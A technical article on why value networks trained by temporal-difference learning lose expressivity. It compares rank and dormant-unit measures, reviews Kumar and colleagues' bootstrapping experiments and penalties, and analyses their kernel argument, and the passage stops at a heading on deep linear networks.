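# Loss of expressivity in value networks trained by temporal-difference learning

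## How a value network learns from its own predictions, and how its expressivity is measured

A value network loses expressivity when the range of value functions it can represent or quickly learn shrinks during training. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. Many agents use a value network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, and train it towards targets that the same network helps to compute. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) reported in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that large networks trained this way come to behave like much smaller ones. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) reported in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*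 that agents' networks get worse at fitting new targets, which they called capacity loss. Researchers still disagree about whether the cause is the self-computed targets, the constant change in those targets, overfitting to the agent's earliest experience, or value estimates that grow out of control. They disagree partly because the research groups did not all measure the same quantity.

### Values, targets and errors

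The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, such as the current screen of a video game. It picks an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and lands in a next state $s'$, and the odds of each outcome depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for picking actions. Later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37 per cent of its worth. The value function, or Q-function, is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

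$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

An agent that knew the value function of the best possible policy, written $Q^*$, could act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in every state.

No table could hold a separate value for every screen of an Atari game, so a neural network $Q_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ approximates the function. This is the value network, or critic. One way to train it is to let the agent play on, add up the discounted rewards it actually collects, and regress on those totals, which go by the name of Monte Carlo returns. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait that long. It exploits the fact that the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. From a single transition $(s, a, r, s')$ it builds the target

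$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s', a')$$

and adjusts $\theta$ by gradient descent to reduce the squared TD error $(y - Q_\theta(s,a))^2$, treating $y$ as a fixed number. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the best estimate at the next state is 20. The target is then 20.8. If the present estimate is 18, the TD error is 2.8 and the estimate moves up. Only the 1 in that target came from the environment. The other 19.8 is the network's own estimate, and if it is wrong, the mistake passes into the value of the earlier state. Computing targets partly from one's own estimates in this way is bootstrapping.

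The bar in $Q_{\bar\theta}$ marks the target network, a delayed copy of the value network. Without the delay, every update to $\theta$ would also shift the target. Some agents refresh the copy at intervals, and others gradually blend the current weights into it. DQN (deep Q-network), the Atari-playing agent studied in much of this research, uses the target above unchanged. When actions are continuous, such as a robot's joint torques, there are too many to compute the maximum practically. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the usual agent for such tasks, therefore trains a second network, the actor, to choose actions. The target for the value network, called the critic, then uses the actor's choice at $s'$.

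Agents usually learn from each transition more than once. They store transitions in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it. The number of gradient updates per environment step is called the replay ratio, or update-to-data ratio. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) lists a ratio of 0.25 for the original DQN, which is one update every four steps, and 1 for SAC. Raising the ratio is attractive when experience is hard to collect, because the agent learns more from each transition. But the network also goes through more rounds of fitting to targets it computed itself, on nearly the same data, so experimenters often raise the ratio to provoke loss of expressivity.

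In online learning, the agent gathers its own data while it trains. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of change that result. The inputs drift because a better policy visits different states, and the targets drift because they depend on estimates that keep changing. Offline learning removes the first kind of drift because the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded transitions, often from another agent's play, without interacting with the environment. The targets still change with the estimates, so offline training can serve as a control for separating the effects of changing data from those of changing targets. However, an offline agent can't try out an action that it wrongly rates highly, so nothing in the data corrects the mistake.

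### Fitted Q-iteration

The moving parts of a real agent are hard to analyse together, so Kumar and colleagues work with a simplified loop called fitted Q-iteration. Iteration $k$ starts by freezing the previous value function $Q_{k-1}$ and using it to compute a target for every state-action pair in the data. The network then takes $T$ gradient steps towards those frozen targets. The result becomes $Q_k$, which supplies the targets for iteration $k+1$. When the policy is fixed and the only job is to evaluate it, one can write the targets for all pairs at once as

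$$\mathbf{y}_k = \mathbf{R} + \gamma P^\pi \mathbf{Q}_{k-1}$$

where $\mathbf{R}$ lists the rewards and the matrix $P^\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to each other one under the policy.

Each iteration is ordinary supervised regression with fixed inputs and labels, but the output of one regression is used to form the labels for the next. Any distortion from fitting therefore carries over into the new labels, and the next fit can distort them again. DQN roughly follows this pattern, with each target network update starting a new iteration. To separate the effects of inherited weights and bootstrapping, an experimenter can re-initialise the weights at the start of every iteration, which stops the network inheriting damaged weights but keeps the bootstrapping, or replace $\mathbf{y}_k$ with Monte Carlo returns, which removes the bootstrapping.

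### Features and singular values

To say what such a network can express, researchers usually cut it at its last hidden layer. The $d$ outputs of that layer are the features, $\phi(s,a)$, and the value is a weighted sum of them:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbf{w}^\top \phi(s,a)$$

Atari networks typically compute the features from the screen alone and keep a separate weight vector for each action, but this changes little in what follows. If the features of $n$ sampled states form the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, the product $\Phi\mathbf{w}$ gives all $n$ values. The features therefore limit which values the last layer can produce. If two states have features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the weights can give them any two values. If the features are $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, the second state's value is twice the first's, whatever the weights. The ordinary rank of $\Phi$ is the maximum number of linearly independent patterns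 of value across the states that the last layer can produce.

Ordinary rank is poorly suited to noisy numerical data because it counts every pattern in full, however faint. Singular values measure how strong each pattern is. A matrix $\Phi$ has directions $\mathbf{v}_k$ in weight space, each paired with a pattern $\mathbf{u}_k$ across the states. Shifting the last layer's weights $\mathbf{w}$ by one unit along $\mathbf{v}_k$ changes the predicted values by $\sigma_k \mathbf{u}_k$. When the singular value $\sigma_k$ is large, a small shift in that direction changes the predictions a lot.

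Leverage also determines how fast the network learns a pattern. Suppose the features are fixed and plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ adjusts only $\mathbf{w}$ to minimise half the mean squared error to fixed targets. Each step then multiplies the error along pattern $k$ by $1 - \eta\sigma_k^2/n$. The network can therefore represent a pattern with a tiny singular value, but learns it very slowly.

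"Expressivity" can mean three things that researchers do not always distinguish. The first is the architecture's capacity, the set of functions it could compute under some setting of all its weights, which training does not change. The second is the narrower set of functions that the network could compute from its current features by changing only the last layer's weights. The third is the set of functions that gradient descent could reach from the current weights in a reasonable number of steps, changing every layer. Lyle and colleagues illustrate the difference with two networks that both output zero for every input and may have the same architecture. In one, the final-layer weights are zero and the features are healthy. In the other, every ReLU unit (a unit that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise) is stuck at zero. The first network can adapt easily to a new target, but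 the second barely can, because a stuck ReLU unit passes back no gradient.

### Counting the dimensions that matter

Kumar and colleagues measure expressivity by the effective rank of the feature matrix, for which they write srank. With the singular values in decreasing order,

$$\mathrm{srank}_\delta(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta\right\}, \qquad \delta = 0.01$$

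Srank is the smallest number of singular values whose sum is at least 99 per cent of the sum of all of them. Describing it as a share of variance is slightly inaccurate, because variance would use the squares of the singular values. When srank falls as a by-product of training a value network, the fall is called implicit under-parameterization.

Lyle and colleagues count differently. Their feature rank is the number of singular values of the scaled feature matrix that exceed a fixed cutoff $\varepsilon$, for which they also use 0.01:

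$$\hat\rho_n(\phi, \varepsilon) = \left|\left\{\sigma \in \mathrm{SVD}\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\Phi\right) : \sigma > \varepsilon\right\}\right|$$

Here SVD means the set of the matrix's singular values. Raw singular values grow with the number of sampled states, so they are scaled by $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the estimate then converges as the sample grows. They deliberately don't divide by the total or by the largest singular value, because they wanted the measure to register features shrinking towards zero everywhere.

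A third version, older than the other two, comes from a signal-processing paper, *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007). It divides each singular value by the sum of them all, $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares, $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k)$. The result is a real number between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it equals the rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) uses this version in some experiments, and so does *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing \|Q\| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

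The names for these measures are used inconsistently. "Effective rank" can mean the 99 per cent rule or the entropy version. "Stable rank" means the 99 per cent rule in Dohare and colleagues and in *Plasticine* (2025), a software framework for this research, but in *SimBa* (2024), a paper on scaling up networks for reinforcement learning, it means a count above a fixed threshold. Two papers can therefore report different "stable ranks" for the same features without either being wrong.

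Srank and feature rank can differ widely. For example, the five scaled singular values 5, 3, 1.9, 0.08 and 0.02 sum to 10. The first two sum to 8 and the first three to 9.9, which is 99 per cent of the total, so srank is 3. All five exceed 0.01, so feature rank is 5. Dividing every feature by 1,000 also divides every singular value by 1,000. Their proportions stay the same, so srank is still 3, but the largest is now 0.005, which is below the cutoff, so feature rank is 0. The last row of the table uses the original values with only the first one raised.

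| Scaled singular values | srank | Feature rank | Entropy-based effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1.9, 0.08, 0.02 | 3 | 5 | 2.93 |
| All five divided by 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 2.93 |
| First raised from 5 to 1,000, others unchanged | 1 | 5 | 1.04 |

With the shrunken features, the last layer can still represent every function that it could before, provided its weights grow a thousandfold, and srank reflects this. But learning is much slower. With a step size of 0.04, plain gradient descent on the original features eliminates the error along the first pattern in one step and needs about 43,000 steps to halve the error along the fifth. On the shrunken features, at the same step size, halving the error along even the first pattern takes nearly 700,000 steps. The feature rank of 0 is therefore a fair description of the network's ability to learn, unless the step size is raised or the earlier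 layers scale the features back up.

In the third row, one singular value has grown and the other four patterns are as strong as before, yet srank has dropped from 3 to 1. The network can still represent every pattern, but their strengths are less balanced. The step size must come down to keep the dominant direction stable, so the network learns the remaining patterns more slowly. Klein and colleagues describe how this could happen in practice, when targets with a large average value push the network to store the offset in its weights and inflate the matching singular values. This matters for the dispute about causes, because a collapse in srank may mean either that patterns have faded or that one has grown, and srank alone cannot distinguish the two.

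The choice of threshold rule causes smaller problems. The example reaches exactly 99 per cent, so Dohare and colleagues, who write the rule with "greater than" where Kumar and colleagues have "at least", would get 4. The srank of a matrix of zeros is not well defined. The srank code published by Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* returns 1 in that case, as it does for features with one strong direction. Lyle and colleagues show that in an idealised model with no rewards and an unlimited number of output heads, the features decay to zero, feature rank goes to 0 and srank goes to 1. Sample size also matters, because no rank can exceed the number of states in the sample. Gulcehre and colleagues use 512 states, and Lyle and colleagues use 5,000 for their main comparison.

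More fundamentally, all three counts measure how many patterns are available but not whether they are the useful ones. A value function that follows a single pattern across the states needs only one dimension, if it is the right one, and Kumar and colleagues note that some loss of rank in supervised learning usually helps a network to generalise. They therefore add a more direct test. In small gridworlds, where they can compute $Q^*$ exactly, they measure the error that remains after fitting a linear function of the current features to it. $Q^*$ is not available for Atari games, so they use the TD error there. This is a weaker guide because, as Lyle and colleagues point out, a network that can output only zero has a very low TD error in a game where rewards are rare.

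The counts also treat the layers below the last as fixed, although training changes them. Gulcehre and colleagues observe that a deeper network can learn to represent a larger class of functions than a shallower one with the same last-layer rank. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) describes a network with tanh units (smooth units whose output stays between −1 and 1) whose representation rank fell early on while its error stayed constant. Plasticity loss, a broader term than loss of expressivity, means that a trained network learns new things less well than a fresh one.

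### Testing the whole network

The obvious way round these problems is to give the network something new to learn and see how it does. Lyle and colleagues define target-fitting capacity along these lines. Start from weights $\theta_0$, draw a target function $f$, train with an optimiser $\mathcal{O}$ for a fixed budget to obtain $\theta' = \mathcal{O}(\theta_0, P_X, f)$, and record the remaining squared error:

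$$C = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_X}\left[(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x))^2\right]$$

Here $g_{\theta'}$ is the network after training and $P_X$ is the distribution of inputs. The quantity is an error despite its name, so a higher number means less capacity, and "target-fitting error" is the less confusing label. For Atari agents, they save the weights at intervals during training, create a second network with random weights, and train the saved network to reproduce the random one's outputs on states from the replay buffer. They use random targets because, with the agent's own TD targets, the network stuck at zero would have had a low error in a game without rewards.

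Unlike a rank, this measure covers every layer and the optimiser, which is a great advantage. But it requires a full training run for each saved network and each target. The result also depends on how long the networks train and which targets they are given, and there is no neutral way to choose either. Long training can hide a slowdown that shorter training would expose, and random functions may be harder or easier to fit than the value functions the agent will need. In tests on images of handwritten digits, Lyle and colleagues found the effect easiest to measure when a fresh network could fit the target well but not trivially. Some larger networks showed a loss of expressivity only on the harder targets, so a null result may mean that the test was too easy.

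The error also needs a baseline, because if it rises during training, the network may have deteriorated, or the states now in the replay buffer may be harder to tell apart. Klein and colleagues' definition of plasticity loss separates these causes by subtracting the error of a freshly initialised network trained on the same final task with the same optimiser. The difference is the part of the error that comes from the network's history.

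### Counting inactive units

The last common measure goes inside the network and needs no extra training. Sokar and colleagues score each hidden unit by its average activation relative to its layer. For unit $i$ in layer $\ell$, with $H^\ell$ units and activations $h^\ell_i(x)$,

$$s_i^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i^\ell(x)|}{\frac{1}{H^\ell}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k^\ell(x)|}$$

A unit is dormant at threshold $\tau$ if $s_i^\ell \le \tau$, and the dormant fraction is the number of dormant units in all layers but the last divided by the number of units in those layers:

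$$\beta_\tau = \frac{\sum_\ell H^\ell_\tau}{\sum_\ell H^\ell}$$

where $H^\ell_\tau$ counts the dormant units in layer $\ell$. The formula makes the scores in a layer average 1, although the paper's text has them summing to 1. A layer whose four units have mean activations of 2, 1, 0.96 and 0.04 has those same numbers as its scores. The fourth unit is dormant at $\tau = 0.1$ and not at $\tau = 0.025$. Sokar and colleagues use both of those thresholds in different experiments, and $\tau = 0$ in their first analyses, so a dormant fraction means little without its threshold. The choice of layers varies as well: Bu and colleagues count only the critic's last hidden layer.

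Because the score is relative, it doesn't change when a whole layer's activations shrink by a factor of 1,000. Srank has the same limitation. The score also treats low activation as a sign that a unit is useless, but a unit with low activation can be useful and one with high activation can be useless. Klein and colleagues give the example of a tanh unit whose output stays near 1 on every input. It hardly responds to anything and passes back almost no gradient, yet the score rates it as active because its activation is high. A ReLU unit whose input is positive on every state also counts as active, but it acts as a linear function and adds no flexibility. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) objects more generally that activation describes a unit's current output and leaves out how well the unit can still adapt. *Directions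 of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* also rejects dormancy as a consistent explanation, citing a network of leaky ReLU units, which let a little of a negative input through.

A network can also have many dormant units and still have enough working ones. Bu and colleagues trained critics with 2,048 units per hidden layer to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, at a replay ratio of 16. More than three quarters of the units they counted went dormant, but the agents' returns kept rising.

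## The case that bootstrapping shrinks the representation

A critic with most of its units dormant can still control a simple simulated robot, so some of the lost capacity may have been unnecessary. Kumar and colleagues argue that in many agents the loss goes much further, and that bootstrapping is central to it. Gradient descent tends to find solutions in which a few directions of the feature matrix dominate, although no term in the loss function rewards this. This tendency usually helps in supervised learning. A bootstrapping agent, however, uses the simplified function to compute its next targets, then simplifies again when it fits them. They argue that after enough rounds, a large network behaves like a small one. Kumar and colleagues prove versions of the claim for two idealised networks, but most of the evidence is experimental.

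They describe the damage as aliasing, meaning that the network maps different states to features in a small subspace. Suppose that two screens of the submarine game Seaquest differ only in how much oxygen the submarine has left. If their features are nearly identical, the last layer has to give them nearly identical values, and the agent can't learn that one situation is far more dangerous. Aliasing is harmless or useful when the two screens have the same value. They argue that bootstrapped training produces much more aliasing than supervised training does, but they do not claim that this is the only problem with deep Q-learning.

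### Effective rank offline and online

Kumar and colleagues tracked srank on random samples of 2,048 transitions from the training data, in three kinds of environment. The simplest was a gridworld of 256 cells with randomly placed walls, where the agent had to get close to a fixed goal. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and its input for each cell was a random vector, smoothed so that neighbouring cells had similar vectors. For Atari they used DQN, mostly on five games. In the third kind of environment, they used SAC to control simulated robots from the Gym benchmark.

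The offline experiments gave the clearest results. After an initial period of learning, srank fell in the gridworld, on Atari and on Gym. The initial period matters because *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) proves that early bootstrapped updates can teach a ReLU critic useful features. The Atari agents learned from a random 5 per cent of the 50 million transitions that an earlier DQN agent had recorded for each game. Their srank often ended between 20 and 100, although the last hidden layer has 512 units. At an srank of 100, the other 412 singular values together account for no more than 1 per cent of the total.

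Kumar and colleagues also plotted the individual singular values on Atari and found that the largest grew disproportionately compared with the small ones. At least part of the collapse therefore comes from the large singular values growing rather than the small ones shrinking.

Srank still collapsed with four times as many transitions, covering a much wider range of states. Correcting for the gap between the actions in the data and the actions the agent prefers did not prevent the collapse either. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline algorithm that pushes down the values of actions the data do not support, showed a similar deterioration in srank and scores. In the gridworld, the collapse was worse with 200 gradient steps per fitting iteration than with 10.

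Scores generally fell along with srank, and on Atari the collapse tended to begin near the point where the agent's return peaked. This suggests that the collapse hurts performance, but both curves come from the same training runs, so anything else that worsens with prolonged training would also correlate with both. Gulcehre and colleagues later found several factors that could confound the relationship.

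Kumar and colleagues varied the replay ratio in online training. At higher ratios, DQN's srank fell earlier and further, and its scores were worse. An agent with a ratio of 8 makes eight times as many updates as one with a ratio of 1 over the same number of environment steps, so the difference might come only from longer training. But when they plotted srank against gradient updates, the higher ratios still had lower srank in all but one of the five games. They attributed this to updating on data that change more slowly. Rainbow showed the same pattern across 16 games, even though its improvements on DQN include targets that count several real rewards before bootstrapping.

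The online Gym results were mixed. On Ant, a four-legged robot, more updates per step lowered both srank and performance. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which Kumar and colleagues call simpler, srank rose with more updates and performance was good. The results on these three tasks are consistent with a link between rank and performance, but not with the idea that extra bootstrapped updates always reduce rank. The paper's only explanation for the difference is the difficulty of the task.

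### Whether the remaining features can fit the right values

A network with only 50 strong directions in its features has lost nothing important if those 50 are enough to represent the optimal values. Kumar and colleagues tested this in a gridworld by fitting a new last layer to $Q^*$. The error rose steadily when the rank collapsed, and by the end of training the features could not predict $Q^*$ at all. The lost directions were therefore needed to represent $Q^*$, at least in this gridworld. This is better evidence of harm than the falling scores, because it tests the features directly and does not depend on how the agent explores or chooses actions.

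Another version of the gridworld gave every cell its own input unit, so that no two cells looked alike. The network's rank ended only about five below that of a network trained directly on $Q^*$. The error in fitting $Q^*$ fell during training, and the agent learned good policies. Bootstrapping did little damage where aliasing was mild. But the comparison changes the inputs as well as the rank, and a problem with distinct inputs may simply be easier to learn.

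On Atari, Kumar and colleagues used the TD error as a substitute measure. On Seaquest it rose as srank fell, and the score levelled off. Other games usually showed the same association. Kumar and colleagues take the rising error to mean that the network can no longer fit its own targets. But the targets could also have become larger, since an error of 5 per cent is ten times bigger on a value of 100 than on a value of 10. The Atari evidence for lost expressivity is therefore weaker than the gridworld evidence.

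A later experiment tests the features on harder problems without using $Q^*$. Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026), in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, trained critics offline on simulated robot tasks and, after 500,000 steps, froze every layer except the last two. With standard critics, performance collapsed to near zero on almost every task and hardly recovered. The features learned by then evidently could not support later value functions, even with two layers still training. But the same critics kept working when all their layers kept training, so they had not lost the ability to build new features. Bootstrapping alone also does not explain the collapse, because a different kind of critic, which computes each value through a series of small corrections, learned from bootstrapped targets too and coped with frozen layers on all but one task.

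### The controls

To test whether bootstrapping causes the fall in rank, Kumar and colleagues altered the training targets or the network and measured the effect on srank. The table lists the five variations, and its fourth column shows whether the targets change between fitting iterations.

| Variation | Environment | Bootstrapping | Targets change | Effect on srank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-initialise the network every iteration | Gridworld | Yes | Yes | Still collapses |
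| Evaluate a fixed policy | Atari | Yes | Yes | Still falls |
| Regress to the optimal values | Gridworld | No | No | Stays much higher |
| Regress to the current policy's true values | Gridworld | No | Yes | No significant fall, and can rise |
| Regress to Monte Carlo returns | Atari | No | No | Rises, then levels off |

The rank still collapsed when the network was re-initialised at every iteration, so a bad starting point, or weights that had become harder to train after long training on old targets, cannot fully explain the collapse. Only the targets carry information from one iteration to the next in this set-up, so the problem must be able to pass through them. It remains unclear whether damaged weights also contribute to the collapse in ordinary agents, which are never re-initialised, and whether a re-initialised network would also be slow to learn something new.

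In ordinary Q-learning, the rank might collapse because the agent keeps changing its policy or because the target takes the maximum over the estimated action values. Evaluating a fixed policy removes both possible causes, since the target uses the expected value of the next action under that policy. The rank still fell on five Atari games, with both the smaller and the larger dataset, so neither policy improvement nor the maximum is necessary for the collapse.

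The rank could also fall because $Q^*$ is simple, or because this network always ends up with few strong directions. Training the gridworld network by regression on $Q^*$ tests both explanations. It ended with a much higher srank than the bootstrapped network, so the architecture and gradient descent can preserve more directions, and a network that learns the optimal values does use them. But the targets in this experiment are fixed, so it cannot by itself separate the effect of bootstrapping from the effect of changing targets.

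The fourth variation comes closest to separating the effect of bootstrapping from that of the changing policy. Kumar and colleagues let the policy improve as usual, but at each stage they computed its true value function and trained the network on those values instead of its own estimates. The targets still changed with the policy, but distortions in one fit could not enter the targets for the next. Srank did not fall significantly, and longer training could raise it. They conclude that bootstrapping, rather than the changing policy, is the main cause of falling srank. I would be cautious about how broadly this conclusion applies.

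The gridworld is small, and the values of a nearly converged policy barely change, so these targets may have moved much less than bootstrapped targets do.

On the same five Atari games and datasets, srank rose and then leveled off when the network was trained by regression to recorded Monte Carlo returns, whereas it fell under bootstrapped evaluation of a fixed policy. The network was also the same, so neither the screens nor the amount of data can explain the collapse. But the recorded returns differ from bootstrapped targets in two other ways, because they never change and they include the randomness of whole games. A network that partly fits this noise may need more directions than one that fits smooth estimates.

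No row of the table combines bootstrapping with constant targets, and none could for long, because a bootstrapped target changes whenever the network that computes it changes. In the controls, srank falls with bootstrapped targets but not without them. This is weaker evidence that bootstrapping is enough to cause the fall, and Gulcehre and colleagues later concluded that it is not. The original researchers have also narrowed their claim. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that features stayed stable under bootstrapping when the targets used only actions recorded in the data, and Agrawalla and colleagues now link rank collapse to changing TD targets computed on unseen actions.

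### A penalty on the singular values

If low rank does the damage, raising it should make agents better. Srank is a whole number and gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so Kumar and colleagues used a smooth substitute. They computed the largest and smallest singular values of the features on each minibatch and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{TD}} + \alpha\left(\sigma_{\max}^2(\Phi) - \sigma_{\min}^2(\Phi)\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.001$$

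The penalty shrinks as the largest and smallest singular values approach each other, but in practice it acts almost entirely on the largest. For the singular values 5, 3, 1.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the bracket equals 25 minus 0.0004, and its slope is 10 with respect to the largest value but only −0.04 with respect to the smallest. Lowering only the 5 to 3 would raise srank from 3 to 4 without strengthening any of the faint patterns. Holding down the largest singular value may also restrain the size of the features and of the value estimates. Better scores with the penalty are therefore compatible with the view that growing value estimates are the real problem.

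In the gridworld, the penalty turned the collapse into a gentle decline followed by a plateau, much as in supervised learning, and performance improved. On Atari, Kumar and colleagues tested it on 16 games, including the five on which they had tuned its weight. Offline, with 5 per cent of the data, DQN improved on all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5 per cent, and CQL improved on 11, with a median gain of 14.1 per cent. Plain DQN does badly on small offline datasets, so even a modest gain in points can be a large percentage. CQL was the stronger algorithm without the penalty, and its gain is probably the better guide to the penalty's value.

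In Pong, the penalty failed to raise srank with the larger offline dataset, and the agent's performance was also disappointing. This is weak evidence that rank matters, because it comes from only one game.

The online results were less favourable. At a replay ratio of 4, Rainbow improved on 12 of 16 games, with a median gain of 20.6 per cent, but DQN's median performance fell by 11.5 per cent. The DQN result is awkward for the theory because the researchers had found rank collapse in online DQN. They concede that the penalty "only addresses a symptom" and not the root cause. Kumar and colleagues accordingly write in the abstract that controlling rank collapse can improve performance, though on their project page they write that it does.

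A year later, *DR3* introduced a penalty on the similarity between the features of successive state-action pairs, measured by their dot product. The penalty has no term for rank, yet it generally prevented rank collapse. Adding it to CQL produced a median gain of 31.5 per cent, compared with the 14.1 per cent reported for the singular-value penalty. With REM, another offline algorithm, which trains several output heads on shared features, the new penalty improved scores while lowering srank. The researchers interpret these results to mean that extremely low rank goes with poor performance, but that high-rank features need not be useful.

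## Why bootstrapping might lower rank

The *DR3* penalty usually prevented rank collapse although it has no term for rank, so low rank may result from some other process. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues had offered two mathematical arguments, one using kernel regression and the other using networks without activation functions, to try to show how the simplification in each round of fitting could build up. In *DR3* they focused on the noise in gradient descent instead.

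### Repeated smoothing

The first argument replaces the network with a kernel machine, a model whose predictions depend on fixed similarities between data points. The policy and the dataset are also fixed. In each round, the model minimises the squared error to its targets plus a penalty, with weight $c$, on functions that vary too much between similar points. The penalty stands in for early stopping, since a network that takes only a few gradient steps per round doesn't fit its targets exactly. The solution on the data is

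$$\mathbf{Q}_{k+1} = A\,\mathbf{y}_k, \qquad A = G(cI + G)^{-1}$$

where the matrix $G$ holds the similarities. If a pattern across the data has eigenvalue $d$ in $G$, then $A$ multiplies it by $d/(c+d)$. With $c = 1$, a smooth pattern with $d = 9$ keeps 90 per cent of its size, while a rough one with $d = 1/9$ keeps only 10 per cent.

The targets are $\mathbf{y}_k = \mathbf{R} + \gamma P^\pi \mathbf{Q}_k$. Starting from $\mathbf{Q}_0 = 0$, the first round gives $A\mathbf{R}$. The second gives $A(\mathbf{R} + \gamma P^\pi A\mathbf{R})$, which equals $A(I + S)\mathbf{R}$ if we write $S = \gamma P^\pi A$. Each further round adds one more power of $S$:

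$$\mathbf{Q}_k = A M_k \mathbf{R}, \qquad M_k = I + S + S^2 + \dots + S^{k-1}$$

Suppose $S$ is symmetric and has an eigenvalue $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. Then $M_k$ multiplies the matching pattern by $1 + \sigma + \dots + \sigma^{k-1}$, which equals $(1-\sigma^k)/(1-\sigma)$. The table shows the result for two patterns, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1.

| Rounds | Multiplier for 0.9 | Multiplier for 0.1 | Ratio |
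|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.11 | 2.4 |
| Limit | 10 | 1.11 | 9 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that when $S$ has no negative eigenvalues, the ratio of the smaller multiplier to the larger falls in every round, so the srank of $M_k$ can never rise. They extend the result to normal matrices, whose singular values equal the absolute values of their eigenvalues. These matrices can have negative or complex eigenvalues, whose powers oscillate, so the theorem guarantees that the ratio falls only along some infinite sequence of rounds. They also state in the printed theorem that the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger in $M_k$ never exceeds the same ratio in $S$. That can't be right, because in this example the ratio is 0.11 in $S$ and 1 in $M_1$, but the proof that the ratio falls doesn't depend on this claim.

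It is less clear how much this explains. In the example, the spread levels off at 9 to 1, so the weaker pattern still has 10 per cent of the total, and srank is 2 in every round. More generally, if the eigenvalues of $S$ lie between 0 and 0.99, every singular value of $M_k$ lies between 1 and 100, and srank cannot drop below about half the number of dimensions. The collapse on Atari often went much further. The full map from rewards to values, $A M_k$, can have a lower srank than $M_k$ because $A$ shrinks the rough patterns again, but the theorem covers only $M_k$.

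More seriously, the same spread appears when learning goes perfectly. Take two state-action pairs, each of which leads back to itself with probability 5/9 and to the other with probability 4/9, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Set $c$ to zero, so that every round fits its targets exactly. Then $A$ is the identity and $S$ has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, as in the table. If both pairs have a reward of 1, each has a value of 10, because the agent collects that reward forever. If one has a reward of 1 and the other −1, their values are only 1.11 and −1.11, because the agent soon switches between them. The multipliers in the last row are therefore the correct values. The rank measure falls in this example while the estimates converge to the true values, so the falling rank of $M_k$ does not by itself show that the model becomes unable to represent the true value function, as Kumar and colleagues infer. When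 $c$ is above zero, the estimates end up wrong, but the theorem does not measure that error.

$M_k$ is also not a feature matrix. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) study the kernel that describes very wide networks in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*. For two inputs, this kernel is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, and it determines how much an update on one input changes the prediction on the other. They prove that in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays constant during training, even when the batches and TD targets change, so a network in that limit has no changing features that could lose rank. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute $S$ for a real network, and treat the learned features as its practical counterpart.

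The assumption that $S$ is normal is restrictive, but it matters less. Kumar and colleagues state a version for almost all matrices that counts eigenvalues instead of singular values. They found that the two counts followed nearly identical trends for learned features on Atari and in a gridworld. The argument is weakest in the step from $M_k$ to learned features.

### Self-distillation

Kumar and colleagues adapted the kernel derivation from *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020), which analyses a supervised model that repeatedly retrains on its own predictions. The original labels enter only once. Each later round applies another smoothing matrix to the previous round's output, so the smoothing factors multiply. If the factors stayed at 0.9 and 0.1, two patterns of equal size would shrink to 0.729 and 0.001 of their original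 size after three rounds, and the srank of the combined map would drop from 2 to 1. (In the paper's model, the factors change from round to round.) The paper proves that the solution relies on fewer and fewer patterns and finally collapses to zero. A few rounds can reduce overfitting, but further rounds make the model too simple to fit the data.

Bootstrapping resembles self-distillation because a model supplies its own labels, but in bootstrapping the reward enters the targets again in every round. This is why $M_k$ is a sum that includes the identity matrix rather than a product. With the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, no multiplier drops below 1. Self-distillation is a good model of bootstrapping only when the rewards and transitions change the targets very little.

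### Deep linear networks

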